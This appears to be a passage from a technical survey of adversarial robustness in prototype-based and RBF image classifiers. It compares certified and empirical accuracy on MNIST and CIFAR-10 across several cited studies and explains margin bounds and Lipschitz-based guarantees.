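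The classifier is inaccurate on photographs because its prototypes are points in pixel space, where distance is a poor measure of what a photograph shows. On CIFAR-10, it mislabelled 59.35% of clean images, and Saralajew and colleagues could guarantee the right label for only about 20% of images under perturbations of up to 8/255. Robustness also depends on the type of training. A related model that turns distances into kernel scores, much as RBF detectors do, made fewer errors on clean MNIST digits, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

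The margin can understate the distance to the decision boundary. With a cat prototype at (0, 0), a dog prototype at (4, 0) and an input at (0, 3), the distances to the prototypes are 3 and 5. The margin is half the difference, or 1, but the boundary is 2 away. Voráček and Hein (2022) compute the exact distance in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*. For one MNIST model at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, using the exact distance instead of the margin raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.4% to 67.1%. Their own model reached 73.0%, versus 62.8% for the best neural network with a non-random guarantee in their comparison.

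Voráček and Hein also placed prototypes among the activations of several layers of a fixed AlexNet, much as prototype-based detectors do. This model labelled 80.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a guaranteed accuracy of 40.5% against changes that move the activations by a limited distance. But ordinary pixel attacks cut its accuracy to 23% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and to 0% at 8/255.

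*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) explains the gap between robustness in activation space and robustness to input changes. If a classifier withstands changes of up to size r in activation space, and the network stretches distances by at most a factor of L, the whole system withstands input changes of up to r/L. With r = 5 and L = 100, that is 0.05. An ordinary network has no useful limit on L, and computing L exactly is intractable even for two layers.

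Khan and colleagues therefore penalise stretching during training. On MNIST, their prototype classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of the versions without the penalty collapsed. Training measures stretching only on random noise, so this test result does not guarantee robustness. Attackers choose far worse directions, as Melis and colleagues' robot experiments showed.

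RBF kernels make robustness even harder to guarantee. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) lists guaranteed accuracy for its distance-based models but none for its RBF models. In one comparison, the RBF model was more accurate than the distance-based model on clean inputs (92.2% vs. 80.5%) but less accurate under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58 (29.9% vs. 44.6%). FADER combines RBF kernels with a network that has no known bound on how much it stretches the distance between inputs, so the only evidence of its robustness comes from failed attacks.
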